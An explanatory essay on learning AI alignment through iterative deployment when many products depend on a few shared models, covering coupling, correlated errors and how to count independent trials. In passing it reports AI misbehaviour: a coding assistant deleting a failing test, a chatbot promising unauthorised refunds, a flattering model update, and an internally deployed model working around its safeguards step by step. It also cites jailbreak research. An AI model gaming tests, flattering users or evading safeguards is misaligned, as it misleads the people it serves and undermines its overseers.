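# Learning AI alignment by trial and error when everyone relies on the same few systems

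## How AI developers learn from systems already in use

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. A customer-service chatbot that promises refunds its owner does not give is misaligned in a small way, and so is a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Nobody can predict every way such systems will go wrong, so developers learn much of what they know about alignment by releasing a system, watching what happens and correcting it. They call it iterative deployment when they release systems in steps and use what they see at each step to make the next one safer.

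Many AI products now run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that can support many kinds of product. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Few companies can pay that, and many others build on those companies' models. A single fault in a model may then appear in a bank's help line, a clinic's letters and a pupil's homework in the same week. Trial and error is a good way to learn. Whether it still works when so many trials involve the same few models depends on how developers learn from systems in use.

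### One turn of the loop

Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. They then use post-training to shape the base model for use. They may train it further on chosen examples, reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others, or, in mathematics and programming, reward answers they can verify as correct. They alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

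Developers build AI models into products that people can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Developers can offer such a system to the public themselves. They can also sell access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

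Suppose a furniture shop builds a chatbot on a developer's model, and the chatbot begins to promise refunds against the shop's policy. A customer complains, or the shop's bookkeeper notices the losses. The shop may or may not tell the developer. Somebody has to find the cause. The shop may have written unclear instructions, its software may have given the model an outdated policy, or post-training may have rewarded agreeable answers so strongly that the model gives way to any customer who insists. Each cause needs a different fix. New instructions change only the shop's chatbot, while another round of post-training changes the model for every company that adopts the new version, and the developer has to test and release it again. Developers rarely repeat pre-training, because training the existing model further is far cheaper.

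Trial and error can also happen inside a company. In July 2026 OpenAI described how a model in internal use had worked around its safeguards through steps that each looked acceptable. The company paused the model's internal deployment, began to monitor whole sequences of actions and built new tests from the incidents. Outsiders seldom see this much. The public knows little about how developers build, evaluate and safeguard their most advanced models, and knows least about those used only by the companies' own staff.

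### The case for learning by release

OpenAI has argued for iterative deployment at more length than most. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed deploying weaker systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. This would give people time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low and reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations.

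A later statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, connects this advice to a view of how AI progresses. In a "discontinuous" world, powerful AI arrives in one leap. Developers can learn little about it from today's systems and can only practice for it by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". In a "continuous" world, AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers learn how to make the next system safe from the current one, so they learn less if they hold a system back. OpenAI believes the world is continuous, and it cited its own handling of GPT-2 in 2019 as an example of the older, more fearful approach.

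OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It published a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, who took part in that release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company was rewriting its history. Brundage wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and that none of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden AGI (quoted in Nolan, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, 2025).

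Documents from the time mostly support him. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes four versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February, May, August and November 2019. They had 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The gaps between releases gave the company time to study each version before deciding about the next. In August, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a research partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could still change its plan for the largest one. In November, its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported a measurement that had influenced the decision. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions, and the scores rose from 6.07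 out of 10 to 6.72 and then only to 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the last increase was small enough to make it more inclined to release the largest version.

The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was effectively iterative deployment, although OpenAI may not have planned it that way from the start. The February announcement contains no timetable for the larger versions, and the phrase "staged release" first appears in a May update. OpenAI's chief executive gives roughly the same account in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), where he calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. The lessons of 2019 also concerned misuse by people far more than alignment, so the episode is better evidence that a company can release a model in stages than that doing so reveals misaligned behaviour.

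The dispute over GPT-2 is about the burden of proof. Brundage feared a rule under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, adds that GPT-2 was known to be harmless only in hindsight, and that the staged release was a way to find out while OpenAI could still hold back. It could hold back only the larger versions, because nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for present systems, provided developers also use it to learn when to stop.

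OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment depends on how closely one system resembles the next. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the approach works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would differ so little. Mowshowitz lists several past models that looked like jumps, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and expects future jumps at which existing safety methods stop working. OpenAI does not treat continuity as guaranteed. It grants that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it foresees models too risky for general release, which it might confine to controlled settings or trusted users.

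### Why many small errors can make a society safer

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general case for trial and error in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania broke down that March. Critics of nuclear power took the accident as proof that society should have demanded more safety beforehand. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) replied that nobody learns without error. First versions of anything are rarely reliable, and they improve because people find the faults in use. The fewer the trials, the fewer the mistakes to learn from, and "the more error remains uncorrected". A society that forbids every trial whose outcome it cannot guarantee will therefore keep its existing dangers for longer.

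Wildavsky compared two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means preventing harm. Wildavsky and his co-author Adam Wildavsky explain in an encyclopedia article on Econlib that doing this well requires knowing what the harm will be, how probable it is and which remedy will work without making things worse. Often nobody knows. Resilience means coping with harm once it has occurred and learning from it, which requires less foresight but ample wealth, knowledge and organisation. *Searching for Safety* (1988) argues that resilience is usually the better strategy, though society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Anticipation is better when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it.

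This argument depends on errors being small and dispersed. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, James Short's (1990) review of the book, quotes the advice to "sample the unknown in small doses" and what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, that the whole stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. Backups protect the whole only if a part and its backup fail independently. In the letter of 1979 Wildavsky, despite his reputation as a friend of risk, wanted a variety of energy sources, so that trouble with any one would leave others to fall back on. If nuclear power had been about to dominate the industry, he "would want to limit it". He also warned that when large organisations gather many risks together, an unexpected failure is more likely to be catastrophic, partly because they respond to it in one uniform way that is probably both wrong and late.

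Wildavsky blamed this concentration of risk on excessive precaution, whose costs drive out small competitors. In AI, the cost of building a leading model can have the same effect even without a regulator. Wildavsky recommended something like a thousand companies each trying out their own system. If those companies all send their requests to one model, they bring back part of the danger he described, though they look much the same from the outside.

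Short doubted even the original argument. Wildavsky inferred from rising life expectancy and similar trends that the benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers. Short answered that better health owes much to monitoring and scientific study, which governments that favoured anticipation had helped to bring about. He also questioned whether a company's short-term interests favour the kind of trial and error that leads to safety, and pointed out that the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who gain from the experiment. All three objections apply readily to a developer that tests a model on its customers.

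### Six conditions for learning

Trial and error in AI works only under certain conditions. Developers must notice a failure and find its cause before they can repair it, and they must complete the last steps of the loop by a deadline. Wildavsky's argument also requires small harms and variety, and OpenAI's idea of a continuous world requires the next system to resemble the present one.

1. Somebody notices the failure. A shopkeeper who has an assistant add up the week's receipts will discover a wrong total when the bank statement arrives. If the assistant writes a job advertisement that puts off two good applicants, the shopkeeper will never hear of it.
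2. Somebody traces the failure to a cause. A phone assistant enters a dental appointment an hour late. Perhaps the model misread the message, or perhaps the phone is still on holiday time, and the owner can correct the clock and try again.
3. The harm stays limited. A wrong roasting time spoils one dinner.
4. The correction arrives in time. A homework helper that teaches a false rule for dividing fractions does little damage if the developer repairs it before the examination.
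5. The trials differ enough. Ten cafés translate their menus with the same model, and all ten menus contain the same wrong word for "aubergine". The owners have ten bad menus between them and one piece of news about the model.
6. The lesson holds for the next system. A student finds that asking for page numbers stops an assistant from inventing quotations. After the next update the assistant invents the page numbers as well.

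Coupling is any link that makes separate deployments likely to fail together, such as a common model, a common interface or an update that reaches everyone at once. Most plainly, it makes harm harder to limit, because a shared model that gives the wrong roasting time gives it to every kitchen that asks. It also leaves less time for correction. When a fault spreads gradually, developers can act on the first complaints before it reaches everyone else, but when it appears everywhere on the same day, almost everyone is already affected. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 came close to this.

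Reliance on the same few systems can make faults both easier and harder to trace. When an identical fault appears in a thousand unrelated products, investigators can quickly trace it to whatever the products have in common. But if all of them received the same update on the same day, and the update contained several changes, investigators may struggle to tell which change caused the fault because they have no unchanged product to compare.

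Even without coupling, people can miss a failure or fail to carry its lesson forward. A clinic that runs its own independent model may overlook a subtle error for years, and what it eventually learns may not apply to the replacement. Spreading users across many independent models would solve neither problem, and might make rare faults harder to notice because fewer people would use each model. None of the six conditions helps after a failure that allows no second attempt, which OpenAI includes in its range of risks.

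How much coupling hinders learning depends on what counts as a trial, which here can mean one use of a system, one release, or one system design. A million conversations with a newly released chatbot are a million uses, but they belong to one release of one design. They are plenty for learning about a fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000, because about ten cases should turn up. But they are only a single trial of whether the developer's tests reliably stop bad releases, or of whether systems of that design stay within their limits. Coupling may thus leave developers with many observations but few independent experiments. For alignment, the important questions are how many independent experiments remain and whether developers can learn enough from them before the next failure reaches everyone.

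## How separate deployments come to fail together

Two pharmacies might print the wrong dose on a label in the same week because both use a model that misreads a certain abbreviation. The model is then a common cause, a shared part whose fault shows up in many deployments at once. The mistake could also have started in one pharmacy's software, which sent the patient's record to the other pharmacy, whose software copied the error. This spread of a fault from one deployment to another is called propagation.

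If the pharmacies share a faulty model, checking the records that pass between them will not help, because each would make the mistake on its own. If the error instead spread through a record, checking incoming records would protect the second pharmacy even before anyone repaired the software at the first.

### Tight coupling

The accident at Three Mile Island, which prompted Aaron Wildavsky to defend trial and error, led the sociologist Charles Perrow to argue in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Four things failed at the reactor. Perrow later wrote in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* that operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

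Perrow blamed such accidents on complexity combined with tight coupling. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned. A tightly coupled system has little slack, because its steps must follow one another without delay, there is only one way to reach the goal, and spare supplies and people are scarce. In a system with both traits, a small fault sets off further faults faster than anyone can understand and correct them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision.

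Coupling is tight when a flaw can take effect before anyone has a chance to catch it. Two clinics that write letters with the same model are coupled, since one flaw can affect both. The coupling is tight if the software emails each letter as soon as it has written it, but not if a nurse reads every letter before the morning post.

Perrow also described a dilemma that fits shared AI models well. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires local control, because only the people close to the work can make sense of an odd failure. An AI developer can change a model for everyone, but the furniture shop's bookkeeper sees the strange refunds.

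Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the most dangerous of these systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts much of his diagnosis but finds his conclusion too pessimistic. It objects that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds parts and therefore complexity. Decoupling can make a system simpler. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake. At least five kinds of link connect AI deployments, and people can loosen each of them, though only by giving something up.

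### One model behind many products

Products built on the same model share its faults from the day of release, so they can fail together without a fault spreading from one to another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical fraud-detection system with five agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), all versions of the same base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model misclassifies, and every agent misses it. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence that the payments are legitimate.

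A company can weaken this link by giving some of the same work to another developer's model and comparing the answers. This costs money and helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

Nobody publishes a full count of how much work runs on each model, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* notes that market-share data are hard to obtain. The best recent figures come from finance. Researchers surveyed 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms, for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Fintech News. Among the financial firms, 76% used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic. Some 63% ran internal workflows on models that other companies had built.

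The shares add up to more than 100% because many firms use several providers. Using several does not always protect a firm. A bank may use one provider for customer letters and another for programming, with no substitute ready for either. On the other hand, the 76% includes every firm that uses any OpenAI model for anything, so a fault in one particular model would directly affect fewer firms, and perhaps only a small part of their work.

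Concentration among model providers may be easing. OpenAI's share of the AI uses disclosed by the world's largest banks fell from roughly half to about a third by the end of 2025, according to Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals*. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", and only eight developers, up from two three years earlier, offer a model that no other beats on quality at its price. Most of the financial industry therefore uses models from a handful of developers, though it doesn't depend on any single model.

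### Shared hosting and interfaces

Different models can fail at the same time if they run in the same data centre or receive requests through the same network. A power failure stops the servers, the API returns errors, and every product that depends on it stops answering. The cloud market is more concentrated than the model market. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms reported, and the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers reported. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the top three cloud companies served more than 80% of financial firms.

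Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. At about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time, a routing error began locking some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. OpenAI applied a fix 34 minutes later, but errors then rose again. Anthropic's outage affected several Claude models and disrupted its website, API and coding tool until 9:16. Grok's outage affected its website, its mobile service and its APIs in the eastern and western United States, in some cases for about three and a half hours.

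SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole capacity of a Memphis data centre whose chips SpaceXAI owns, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, so an outage at one site may have brought down the services of two competitors. But Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue, and nobody has confirmed that all three companies' outages had the same cause.

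Coincidence is hard to rule out when several services fail at once. If three services were each down for one hour in a hundred and failed independently, all three would be down together for one hour in a million, or about one hour in 114 years. Odds that low would point to a shared cause, but services may fail more often when demand is high, and a weekday morning in the United States is busy for all of them, so a coincidence may be more likely than that.

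The outages may also have spread from one service to another. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that some users of the social network X suggested people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, which does not support this explanation, but the mechanism is plausible. Many companies keep a second provider as a fallback, and switching to it during an outage could overload it too. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, points out that such a fallback does little good when several services fail at once.

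A company can depend less on a single host by renting from two, or by keeping a small model on its own machines for urgent work. The blogger prue (2025) recommends in *AI in Government* that governments copy an old American defence policy that required at least two factories to be able to make each critical electronic component. Separate hosts may still have parts in common. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, in 2023. A fault in Nvidia's software could therefore affect rival clouds.

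Outages are a poor guide to alignment failures, though. Users notice an outage at once, and it ends when engineers restore the service. People lose working time, but the answers they have already received are unaffected. A misaligned answer looks like any other and triggers no error message. If a model has spent months giving bookkeepers the answers they want to hear, restoring an earlier version does not correct the accounts they have already prepared.

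Outages and bad advice also come from different shared parts. Claude and Grok may have gone down together because they used the same site, but sharing a site is no reason to expect them to give the same bad advice. Two copies of one model, running in Memphis and Dublin, will seldom go down together, but they have all the same flaws.

### Updates that arrive together

When a developer changes the model behind an API, every product that uses the model can change, even if the products' owners do nothing. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users and the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 both reached a great many users quickly.

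The same update can cause different problems in different deployments. Suppose a new version of a shared model gives longer explanations than the old one. A recipe site becomes tedious, a tax program that expects a bare number reads the wrong figure out of a sentence, and a school's marking tool starts to give away the answers. Each owner looks for the cause in their own software, so it may take some time before anyone suspects the update.

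Owners can weaken this link without changing developers, if the developer lets them stay on their current version until they have tested the new one on their own cases. They will finish testing at different times, so those who switch early can warn the rest. But those who switch late keep the old version's faults for longer, including any the developer has already fixed. Developers also eventually retire old versions, so the remaining customers must all switch by the same deadline.

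### Common descent

Models from rival developers can have the same fault even if they run on separate machines and share no updates. Reid and colleagues list three reasons: the models have similar internal designs, their developers train them on overlapping sets of web pages, and the developers shape their answers with similar methods, such as rewarding the answers that people prefer. If thousands of web pages repeat the same wrong advice about mushrooms, several developers may independently train that advice into their models. If people tend to prefer agreeable answers, each developer that rewards those preferences may end up with a model that flatters its users.

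Distillation can also spread mistakes from one model to another. A developer collects one model's answers to a large number of questions and trains a second model to give similar answers. This is a cheap way to pass on skills, but the second model, called the student, can also learn the mistakes of the first, called the teacher. If the teacher always treats a certain kind of contract as binding when it is not, the student may do the same, and a company that distils a third model from the student may pass the error on again. Correcting the teacher afterwards does not correct the other two models.

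Developers can reduce the risk by checking the teacher's answers independently, for example by running the programs it writes, and by recording which model produced which training examples. If somebody then finds a fault in the teacher, they would at least know where to look. Customers have fewer options, because a company that buys from two developers for safety usually cannot tell how much ancestry the two models share.

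### Systems that act on each other's outputs

Reid and colleagues also imagine a manufacturer with four agents. The forecasting agent misreads sales of 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent trusts the forecast and orders materials at a premium for fast delivery. The planning agent sees both the forecast and the orders, and rearranges the factory. The transport agent books lorries and warehouses. By the time a manager notices, the company has committed millions. Only the forecasting agent made a mistake, but the others did their jobs properly with its false number, and each added something that made it look more credible.

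This chain is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because each step starts as soon as the last one ends. The company could add slack by having a person approve any order ten times the usual size, or having the purchasing agent compare the forecast with last year's sales. A second agent that only reads the first one's reasoning offers less protection, since agents tend to go along with one another. Reid and colleagues warn that a group of agents can become more confident with every message even if no member was very confident at the start.

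Errors can also spread between systems through something they all observe and affect, such as a market price. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with a single asset. In each run, copies of one language model traded alongside random traders for 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. The copies saw the price, its recent history, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the true value, then chose whether to buy, sell or hold. Their orders moved the price, and the next round started from the new price, so an error in one round affected what every copy saw in the next.

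When the AI traders had accurate information, the average gap between price and true value shrank steadily as they replaced the random traders. With only AI traders in the market, the gap was between about 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

Every agent then saw eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30% too high. Suppose the value has just risen to 120 and the price is still 100. An agent should buy, but one that corrects for a 25% overestimate puts the value at 96 and sells. In markets made up entirely of these agents, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction every time with neutral comments, but 42% of the time with the misleading ones.

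Adding agents does not help, for a reason that Ross and colleagues express in a formula. They divide each agent's order into a part that responds to the gap between price and value, and a remainder. Random remainders cancel out in a large crowd, while shared ones do not. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between any two agents, then the variance of their average across N agents is

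(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The part divided by N shrinks as agents join, while ρσ² stays the same. To estimate ρσ², Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and about 0.010 of that would be left no matter how many agents joined.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no detectable difference. If that holds generally, a firm that buys from two leading developers gains less independence than it might expect. The evidence is fairly limited, however. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and the pairs are not independent observations because each model appears in six of them.

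The false comments in the market simulation told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the damage may have come from agents following instructions rather than from poor judgement. Each market contained copies of only one model, which makes the coupling about as strong as it can be, and the researchers ran each condition only three times. In a real market, other traders could profit by betting against the crowd and push the price back. The simulation is good evidence that a shared false belief can compound through its effect on prices, but we don't know how often real trading agents would come to share one.

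### From models to people

People who consult the same models might also pass on those models' errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Spiro put 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that the three models tended to make the same mistakes. Of these questions, 179 were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first after 1 February 2023.

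The community's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. That alone is little evidence that the models influenced the community, because people learn more about an event as it approaches, and their later forecasts and the models' may both have been closer to the truth. After Spiro allowed for this, the community moved only a further 0.23 points towards the model for every 10 percentage points between the model's forecast and the community's earlier one. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.27 to 0.73 points, so the data are consistent with either no influence or a modest one.

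A study of this size would detect an effect that small only 23% of the time, and Spiro estimates that a study would need about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy a model, because they are unusually good. Their combined forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared error, where 0 is perfect) of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. Metaculus combines forecasts by taking a kind of median, which barely moves if a few people copy a model.

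The timing weakens the test further. The later forecasts could date from February 2023, only two months after ChatGPT appeared and before any of the three models came out, so nobody on Metaculus could have consulted those models then. The result is therefore very weak evidence about people who now ask a model for advice every day, and weakest of all about people with no forecasting record.

Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, people had overestimated the chance of events in much the same areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. After ChatGPT the resemblance disappeared, though with so few topics the change could easily be chance. Spiro explains the earlier match by suggesting that the models learned human biases from human writing. If so, the errors of people and models have a common cause in the texts that shaped both, and someone who asks a model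 for a second opinion may get their own bias back.

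## How to count independent experiments

Suppose 20 products switch to the same new release of a model, and within a month four of them draw serious complaints from customers. The developer estimates that 20% of products on a new release will draw such complaints. That estimate is fairly good if the 20 products succeeded or failed independently. If one flaw in the model caused all four sets of complaints, the developer has learned a lot about that flaw, but much less about how often products will fail on the next release.

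The correlation ρ measures how strongly the products' outcomes are related. At ρ = 0, one product's failure has no bearing on the others, and at ρ = 1, either all the products fail or none does. If each product has a 20% chance of failing and one has failed, the chance that a particular other product has failed too is 28% at ρ = 0.1 and 60% at ρ = 0.5.

### From correlation to a number of trials

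The effective number of trials is the number of fully independent trials that would give as much information as the correlated ones observed. In this example, a trial is one product's use of the release for a month. If each outcome has variance σ² and each pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, each pair has covariance ρσ². The variance of the average of n outcomes is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice, so

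variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This is the formula that Ross and colleagues used for their trading agents, in a different arrangement. The average of n_eff independent outcomes would have variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The statistician Leslie Kish named the denominator of this fraction the "design effect" in 1965. Survey researchers need it when they interview several people from the same household, who tend to give similar answers.

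The 20 products count as about 6.9 independent trials (20 / 2.9) at ρ = 0.1, and about 1.9 (20 / 10.5) at ρ = 0.5. The developer's estimate of 20% would have a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of 9 percentage points if the products were independent, 15 points at ρ = 0.1, and 29 points at ρ = 0.5. With an error of 29 points, the developer knows very little about the failure rate.

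As the number of products n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.1, the limit is 10 trials, and a thousand products already count as 9.9. At ρ = 0.5, the limit is two trials.

*Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, gives a more general formula for when some pairs of products have more in common than others. The number of independent trials is the sum of the entries of R⁻¹, where R is the matrix of pairwise correlations. If all the correlations are equal, this reduces to the formula above. According to the paper, some researchers calculate an "effective number" differently, which in the equal case replaces ρ with ρ². By that method, the 20 products at ρ = 0.5 would count as 3.5 trials instead of 1.9, so published figures are not always comparable.

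### Five models worth 1.6 judgments

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to five language models. Future quantum computers may break much of today's encryption, so organisations need to know which of their programs use it. The researchers ran the models on local machines, asked them about more than 65,000 Linux software packages, and took a majority vote. All five gave a usable answer for 63,529 packages.

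On average, the models answered yes for 8.2% of packages. If they had answered independently, the number of yes answers per package would have had a variance of 0.3777. The observed variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large. That ratio is the design effect, so the five models were equivalent to 5 / 3.1, or about 1.6, independent judgments. Because the correlation between their answers was about 0.52, adding more similar models could raise that number to at most roughly two. All five models answered yes for 1,669 packages, but if they had answered independently, they would probably not have done so for any.

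However, the calculation uses the models' votes, not their errors. Some packages do contain encryption, and good judges should agree about them. This method would count five perfect judges as one, because they would agree about every package. So part of the 0.52 correlation comes from real differences between packages, and 1.6 probably understates how many independent chances the group had to catch a mistake.

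Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only items that have the same true answer. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven models judge whether proposed solutions to reasoning problems were right, with each model judging every solution ten times. They measured the correlation between judgments separately for right and wrong solutions. On a set with about equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, ten judgments by one model were still worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

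Another way is to correlate the errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could raise that only to about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

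### Many uses of a few models

A developer may have millions of uses to learn from but only a few models. Suppose a training method can produce many possible models, each with its own failure rate. Let τ² be the variance of those rates from one model to another, and σ² the variance from one use of a model to the next. If the developer trains K models separately and observes m uses of each, the average failure rate across all the uses has variance

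τ²/K + σ²/(Km)

The correlation ρ between two uses of the same model is τ²/(τ² + σ²), the share of the total variance that lies between models. Medical researchers define ρ the same way when they test a treatment on whole hospitals or schools, as in *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*.

Suppose a method produces models that fail in 2% of uses on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between models. The developer trains three models and observes 10,000 uses of each. If it only wants to know how often these three fail, the variance between models, τ², does not matter, and the standard error is about 0.08 percentage points. If it wants to know how often models made by this method fail in general, the standard error rises to 0.58 points, because these three may be unusually good or bad by chance.

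With a hundred times as many uses, the error about these three models falls to 0.008 points, but the error about the method barely changes. With 12 models and the original 10,000 uses of each, the error about the method falls to 0.29 points. The correlation between two uses of the same model is only about 0.005 here, but it has a large effect because each model is used so many times. For judging the method, the original 30,000 uses count as fewer than 600 independent ones.

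A developer with only one model cannot even estimate τ², however many conversations it observes, because it has nothing to compare the model with.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this kind of split in 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They separated each error into a part that the model repeated every time it answered the question and a part that varied between its answers. For the typical model, the repeated part made up 91% of the variance. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models would have been equivalent to about 1.65. Letting copies of a model debate a question made their answers far more alike but hardly changed the error they shared.

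Medical trials have the same problem. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, considered a trial with 15 groups of patients receiving each treatment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a certain small effect, researchers would need 25 patients per group at ρ = 0.02 and 98 at ρ = 0.05. At ρ = 0.10, they would need more groups, however many patients each one had.

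Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, therefore advise adding groups rather than enlarging them where there is a choice. They note that extra patients in a large group may face the risks of research while adding almost nothing to the result. Similarly, if a developer wants to learn about its training method, giving the same model to another million people exposes them to the model's faults and teaches the developer very little more.

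### What counts as another model

Training a leading model several times to compare the results would be extremely expensive, but researchers have done it with smaller ones. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 versions of Google's language model BERT that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples. Most published findings about BERT came from a few trained copies, and the researchers wanted to tell which findings were specific to a copy and which applied to the training procedure in general.

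Repeating the training can overturn results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy varied more between these runs than after any change to the data or the training recipe, and five conclusions that had already been written down turned out to be unsupported. But all three models reliably reasoned in Greek. τ² can thus be large for one behaviour and close to zero for another in the same models.

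Safety behaviour can also differ between training runs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models trained separately with the same data and safety training were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

Repeating a training run with new random seeds shows only how much the results vary by chance under one setup. A developer has to train models on other data or at larger sizes to find out whether its method works there too. Adjusting one existing model for a dozen customers is a poor substitute, because all 12 versions inherit any flaws from the original training.

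### Unequal shares

The two-level formula assumes that people use each model equally. If model i handles a share s_i of all uses and the models are independent, the first term of the variance becomes τ²Σs², where Σs² is the sum of the squared shares. The effective number of models is therefore 1/Σs². Three models with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% count as 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6 equal models. If one model has 90% of uses and ten others have 1% each, the 11 count as about 1.2 equal models.

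Shared faults reduce the count further. If the failure rates of the first three models had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the three models would count as about 1.4 independent ones.

The adjustment applies to the average over all uses, and so to how much the public's overall experience depends on one model. An investigator comparing training methods does not have to weight models by popularity. If each model has been used enough to reveal its failure rate, three independent models can count as three experiments, and the investigator can learn as much from a small competitor's model as from the market leader's.

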